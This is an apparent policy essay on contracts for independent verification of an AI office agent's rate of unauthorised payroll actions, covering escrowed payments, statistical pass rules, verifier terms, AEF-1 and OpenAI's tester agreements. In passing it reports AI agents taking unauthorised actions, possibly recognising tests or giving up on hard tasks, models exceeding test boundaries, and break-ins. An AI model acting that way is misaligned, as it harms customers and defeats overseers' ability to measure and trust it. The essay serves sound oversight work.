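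The office agent's reported 1.0% is closer to the tally sheet, because the developer could lower it by training on similar scenarios or adding rules to the test harness, without making the customer's payroll safer. A fresh test in the customer's own harness rules out both, but the rate could still be low because the agent recognised the test or gave up on difficult tasks.

The main argument for rewards is that findings without consequences change little, as Benin's clinics showed. The developer is best placed to fix the agent, but if it earns the same at 3% as at 1%, it has little commercial reason to pay engineers to do so. Withholding money also means the customer pays in full only if it gets what the developer promised.

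The alternative is to pay only for disclosure and access. The developer is paid for handing over every log on time, answering questions, making staff available and preserving the tested version, whatever the rate is. It then has less reason to hide runs or pressure the verifier. These duties meet Clist's condition fairly well, because a developer can't easily deliver complete logs without revealing what is in them, and the verifier can compare them with compute records. But a developer with a dangerous agent is paid as much as one with a safe agent, so the customer is protected only if it is willing to walk away from the deal after reading a bad report.

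Paying for disclosure and access is better for broad judgements such as "the risk of catastrophe is low", since nobody can yet verify such a judgement well enough to attach a large reward to it. Legal protection is the least suitable reward for a single rate, because it may be worth far more than any one sale and the people whom the agent harms had no say in choosing the measure. A payment for the office agent can be reasonable if it depends on the verifier's fresh test instead of the developer's own figure. Even then, a larger payment gives the developer more reason to cheat. At the 16% chance of exposure assumed earlier, a developer that could gain $10 million by cheating would need to stand to lose more than $62.5 million if caught.

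### A $10 million payment with three outcomes

Suppose the customer uses a reward anyway, and has a neutral third party hold $10 million of the price until the verifier has tested the agent. The verifier earns a flat fee whatever it finds, which also satisfies SB 813's ban on paying verifiers by result.

The payment depends on the 95% interval around the verifier's result. The agent passes if the whole interval lies below the 2% ceiling and fails if the whole interval lies above it. Any other result is undetermined.

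| Verifier's result | Observed rate | 95% interval | Outcome | The $10 million |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12 in 1,200 | 1.0% | 0.5% to 1.74% | Pass | Goes to the developer |
| 3 in 300 | 1.0% | 0.2% to 2.9% | Undetermined | Stays on deposit while testing continues |
| 36 in 1,200 | 3.0% | 2.1% to 4.1% | Fail | Returns to the customer unless a repaired version passes |

The parties can avoid arguing about formulas later by writing the rule as counts. With 1,200 independent scenarios, the agent passes with 14 or fewer unauthorised actions and fails with 35 or more. With 300, it passes with none or one and fails with 12 or more. If the scenarios share templates, the maximum passing count has to be lower. With the overlap assumed earlier, even 12 in 1,200 would be undetermined.

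A developer with a good agent should prefer the larger test, because an agent with a true rate of 1.0% will pass about 77% of the time with 1,200 scenarios but only about 20% with 300. The rule also makes auditor shopping much less rewarding. An agent with a true rate of 2.5% had about a 15% chance of scoring 24 or fewer, but its chance of scoring 14 or fewer is less than one in a thousand.

Under this rule, agents that only just meet the ceiling often won't pass. An agent with a true rate of 1.5% is within the limit but would pass the 1,200-scenario test only about one time in five, and nearly all its other results would be undetermined. The parties therefore need to agree beforehand on who pays for more testing and when it stops.

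If the customer chose 300 scenarios to save money and the result is 3 in 300, the customer should pay for the next 900. The verifier then applies the 1,200-scenario thresholds to the combined count, so the agent passes only if it takes at most 11 unauthorised actions in the new runs. Testing in two stages gives the agent two chances to pass, so an agent whose true rate is exactly 2% has about a 3.3% chance of passing instead of about 1.9%. Parties that object to this can agree to count only the result from all 1,200 scenarios.

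If the full 1,200 scenarios give an undetermined result, such as 20, the developer should pay for one more round of 1,200, because it claims that the agent meets the ceiling. It should also pay whenever the uncertainty comes from logs it withheld. Across all 2,400 scenarios, the agent passes with 34 or fewer and fails with 63 or more. If the result is still undetermined, testing stops, and the customer can take the money back or release an agreed part of it and use the agent only for tasks that don't involve payments. Without a fixed stopping point, the developer could keep paying for tests until one came out well.

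The verifier may also prefer an undetermined result if it earns more for extra rounds. If the contract sets the counts and the price of each round in advance, the verifier has little room to act on that preference. Each month of delay also costs the developer about $42,000 if it has $10 million on deposit and the interest rate is 5%.

Kalkar and colleagues give another reason to allow a third outcome. They want a well-supported finding of insufficient evidence to be valid, so that a company cannot benefit by withholding information. If the only choices were pass and fail, the verifier would be under pressure to treat missing logs as harmless.

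### The terms, what each prevents and what it costs

The sale contract governs the $10 million. The customer, the developer and the verifier sign a second agreement to cover the verification. The durations and amounts below are starting points for negotiation.

| Term | Possible provision for the office agent | Failure it guards against | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Appointment and dismissal | The parties draw one of three qualified verifiers by lot and can dismiss it only jointly, for a stated reason | The developer picks a lenient verifier or removes a critical one | A weak verifier is harder to replace |
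| Scope | The verifier recounts, re-grades and runs fresh scenarios, and may spend 20 more days on anything that could change the result | The verifier notices a problem it has no right to examine | The final bill is less predictable |
| Access and response times | The developer supplies logs within five working days and answers within three, and any delay extends the deadline | The developer runs down the clock | Developer staff must be available |
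| Fee | A flat sum, deposited at the start and paid as the verifier completes each stage | The developer withholds payment after a bad result | Someone must check that each stage is complete |
| Publication | The verifier may publish 30 days after delivering its report, without the developer's approval | The developer suppresses bad findings | Some developers will refuse the check |
| Factual corrections | The developer has ten working days to point out errors, and the verifier decides whether to change the report | Simple mistakes, or lobbying presented as correction | Publication takes longer |
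| Confidentiality | The developer may remove only listed kinds of secret, and the verifier reports whether this affects its conclusions | Leaks, or secrecy that conceals a bad result | Readers cannot check all the evidence |
| Conflicts of interest | The verifier discloses jobs, job talks, shares, donors and other contracts, and updates the list | Hidden reasons to favour one side | Staff lose some privacy, and fewer people qualify |
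| Back-checks | Another organisation re-grades 100 transcripts and can run 300 new scenarios | The verifier is careless or dishonest | A second fee, and more people who see secrets |
| Liability | The developer cannot sue over good-faith testing, and the verifier answers for deliberate or reckless misstatements up to a cap | Legal threats, or a verifier with nothing to lose | Insurance raises the fee |
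| Expiry | The result lapses after six months, or when the model, harness or permissions change | The customer relies on an old figure for a new system | Repeated testing |

The right to dismiss the verifier deserves as much attention as the right to appoint it, because a verifier chosen by lot is not very independent if the developer can remove it halfway through. Fathom's *Independent Verification Goes Mainstream* reports that Anthropic's 2026 policy framework supports safeguards against shopping for lenient evaluators. That position should make it awkward for Anthropic to oppose limits on the developer's choice of verifier.

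The verifier needs a right to widen its work because it can't know at the start what it will find. METR and Redwood Research planned two days on site at OpenAI to investigate the Hugging Face break-in. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) reports that OpenAI then agreed to two more visits, which brought the total to six days. OpenAI could have refused those visits. Even with the extra time, the investigators could not question the model involved or get direct access to the relevant infrastructure data.

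Charnock and colleagues propose that developers grant requests for more access unless they give the evaluator a specific reason for refusing. Kalkar and colleagues would also let a company propose a substitute and have an arbitrator choose between it and the original request. For the office agent, the arbitrator should have a short deadline, perhaps five working days, or the dispute will use up the verifier's time. The report should also distinguish planned tests from those the verifier added later, since a verifier that runs enough tests will eventually find something unusual by chance.

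Publication is likely to be the hardest term to negotiate. Charnock and colleagues describe an *exit clause*, which lets the developer block publication of the findings as long as the public learns the purpose and dates of the review. This may persuade a nervous developer to join a pilot, but it would not suit a customer with $10 million on deposit. That customer should insist on receiving the full findings about its own system, even if the public report omits some evidence. The contract also needs a publication date. When members of Congress wrote to Anthropic about its models' break-ins, they asked whether it would publish METR's findings in full and "By what date?" (Office of Rep. Casar).

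In METR's review at OpenAI, the company could redact any non-public information except an agreed description of the scope and terms of the work. This term was weak because almost everything an investigator learns on site is non-public. A customer should instead ask for a closed list of secrets that can be redacted, such as training methods and customers' personal data. The contract should also cover court orders. Charnock and colleagues suggest that the evaluator notify the developer where the law allows and seek confidential treatment for sensitive material, and that the evaluator's staff keep their whistleblowing rights.

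The contract has to limit the verifier's liability without removing it entirely. Outside tests can go wrong. In August 2026, OpenAI disclosed that models had gone beyond the intended boundaries of tests at two outside partners. Kalkar and colleagues note that a draft federal bill from June would protect licensed verifiers from lawsuits except for wilful misconduct. This would encourage small organisations to enter the market, but a customer would have no claim against a verifier that was merely reckless. Unlimited liability would be just as unsuitable, because a verifier earning $200,000 cannot sensibly guarantee a $10 million payment. Capping liability at the verifier's insurance cover is a reasonable compromise. The contract should also name the customer as someone entitled to rely on the report, because otherwise the customer may have no claim at all.

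An expiry clause needs a matching right to re-test. After outside testing of GPT-5.5's safeguards, OpenAI claimed that it had fixed the problem and that its own outside testers had confirmed the fix. But Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* (2026) reports that the UK AI Security Institute could not properly test the final configuration. The institute therefore could not establish before the release whether the fix worked. The office agent's verifier should have access to the exact version the customer will install, including any repairs made after the main test.

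### AEF-1 and OpenAI's published terms

The parties can borrow from AEF-1 (*Minimum Operating Conditions for Independent Third Party AI Evaluations*), the AI Evaluator Forum's voluntary standard of December 2025. SecureBio, which helped write the standard, describes five kinds of requirements: sufficient access and resources, minimal conflicts of interest, control over the analysis, transparent methods and results, and protection of sensitive information.

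When it applies the standard, SecureBio asks the developer for a version of the model close to the one it will release, and another without safeguards. SecureBio says publicly which versions it received and whether its access was sufficient. It accepts money for some assessments but discloses this, and never lets payment depend on the result. Developers see its reports early to identify confidential business information, but they may not redact results for being unfavourable. SecureBio also states whether any redaction materially affects its conclusions.

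SecureBio also keeps some test tasks private, gives developers only summary scores so that they cannot train for particular tasks, and forbids training on any part of its tests. It publishes corrections when it finds errors or changes its mind. The office agent's contract could adopt all of these practices.

Organisations can endorse the standard and still work under weaker terms. SecureBio's current review for Anthropic requires Anthropic's approval before publication, even though SecureBio's principles give it control over its own public reports. A customer should therefore write the standard's conditions into the contract, so that they bind the developer as well as the verifier.

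OpenAI's terms are more restrictive. *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) includes an appendix of illustrative excerpts from the company's agreements with outside testers. One excerpt lets testers use their work for non-commercial research and publication if OpenAI first approves in writing. Under the excerpted terms, confidential information includes the outputs of unreleased models, the tester's own work and the terms of the agreement.

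On a literal reading, a verifier that found 36 unauthorised actions in 1,200 scenarios on an unreleased model would need OpenAI's permission to tell a customer, or to explain that its contract prevented it from doing so. Releasing the product might not lift this restriction, because the definition of an unreleased model covers individual versions and snapshots. Results from an early snapshot that never reached the public could stay confidential.

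Another excerpt is less restrictive, ending most confidentiality duties after two years, except for trade secrets, and exempting non-commercial publications based on the version OpenAI has made generally available. OpenAI says it reviews publications for confidentiality and accuracy, and it lists reports by METR, Apollo Research and the security firm Irregular that were published after such a review. So requiring written approval does not always prevent publication, but outsiders cannot tell how many findings testers changed or dropped to get approval. In survey answers published by the Future of Life Institute (2025), OpenAI also said it had the final say over what its system cards include, though it shares planned summaries with the evaluator before release.

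The excerpts predate OpenAI's 2026 promise to give outside evaluators wider access, so its newer contracts may differ. The table compares the excerpts and AEF-1 with the terms above.

| Term | AEF-1, as SecureBio describes it | OpenAI's excerpts |
|---|---|---|
| Appointment and dismissal | Not mentioned | Not covered |
| Scope | The evaluator chooses its methods | Not covered |
| Access and response times | Sufficient access, with gaps disclosed | Not covered |
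| Fee | No payment depends on results | Not covered, though OpenAI states the same rule elsewhere in its post |
| Publication | The evaluator controls its report | Written approval required |
| Factual corrections | The developer sees the report early to identify secrets | No separate process |
| Confidentiality | The developer can protect secrets but not hide poor results | Covers results and the contract itself |
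| Conflicts of interest | Disclosure required | Not covered |
| Back-checks | Not mentioned | Not covered |
| Liability | Not mentioned | Not covered |
| Expiry | The evaluator discloses the configuration it tested | No expiry for test results |

AEF-1 is therefore a good base for the clauses on access, publication and conflicts. Neither document helps much with back-checks, liability or expiry, probably because both concern evaluation, not verification. A customer that withholds $10 million is using the result in a transaction, so it has to decide how long the result stays valid and who bears the loss if the result is wrong.

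### What happens after a bad finding

Even a verifier that does everything right may not change a developer's behavior. Miranda Bogen, who runs the AI Governance Lab at the Center for Democracy and Technology, a digital-rights nonprofit, has said that outside testers "can't change companies' behavior without a complementary suite of tools". She pointed to the limits of third-party checks in finance and aviation, according to Broadband Breakfast's *CDT's Miranda Bogen Presses for AI Audits That Can Change Company Behavior* (2026).

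Bogen also co-wrote the centre's September 2026 paper, *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right*. It warns that checkers may come to serve the industry they check (*capture*), and that rules may protect established companies from newer rivals ("regulatory moats"). It notes that most industry proposals concern catastrophic risk and may miss harms to civil rights and liberties. In passages that Kalkar and colleagues quote, the paper describes "much cultural or social entanglement" between evaluators and developers' staff, and warns that a shared outlook could weaken scrutiny.

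A contract can reduce some of these risks. The customer can require that the team include a payroll specialist and that a university do the back-check, so that people outside the small field of AI evaluation see the evidence. The contract can also match the cost of the check to the size of the deal. A $200,000 fee is 2% of a $10 million payment but would be 40% of a start-up's $500,000 sale. If every buyer demanded the same check, large developers would gain an advantage unrelated to safety.

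The consequences of a bad finding should be in the contract before anyone knows the result. If the verifier finds 36 in 1,200, the office agent's contract could provide for these steps:

1. The customer keeps the agent away from payroll at once. If the verifier discovers an immediate danger, it warns the customer without waiting for the factual-correction period.
2. Within ten working days, a named senior employee at the developer accepts the finding or disputes it in writing.
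3. The developer has 60 days to submit a repaired version. The verifier tests it on new scenarios and looks for related faults that the repair may have caused.
4. If the repaired version fails or never arrives, the customer takes back the $10 million and may end the contract.

Charnock and colleagues also want a named senior employee to be accountable for the response, and serious unresolved concerns to go to the board or another oversight body. They observe that no formal procedure of this kind appears in METR's public account of its first assessment inside Anthropic. Anthropic nevertheless fixed one serious monitoring fault within 24 hours of METR finding it. A willing developer may therefore not need the procedure, but a customer is writing the contract for a developer that may be less willing.

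If the developer disputes the finding, Kalkar and colleagues would send technical disagreements to a panel of verifiers who had no role in the original work. The agent should stay off payroll while the dispute is pending. An agent exactly at the 2% ceiling would fail the 1,200-scenario test only about 2% of the time, so the developer can't plausibly blame most failed tests on bad luck. It could have a much better case if the verifier had used the wrong harness or misunderstood the customer's permissions.

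Customers can't expect the government to impose these consequences for ordinary commercial harm. According to Kalkar and colleagues, a draft bill that Anthropic has circulated in Congress would have the government act only if an evaluation found an imminent catastrophic risk. The risk would have to be one that could kill at least 50 people or do $1 billion of damage, for example through a biological weapon or a cyberattack. An agent that paid one month's wages to a stranger would do far less harm than that.

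The industry responds to detailed rules by arguing that no single design suits every developer. According to Frontier Model Forum (2025), the right mix of outside assessments depends on a model's capabilities, how people will use it and the company's existing expertise. The report describes its members' practices without setting a standard. Flexibility has advantages for the office agent, because a better test may appear within months and the developer may know a better way to repair the fault than any the customer could specify. Too many technical requirements could also drive away developers that would otherwise accept a check voluntarily.

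That is a good argument for letting the parties update the tests by agreement and letting the developer choose how to repair the agent, but not for leaving the deadlines or the money open. A developer that has just failed the test has a strong incentive to ask for flexibility, because $10 million is at stake.
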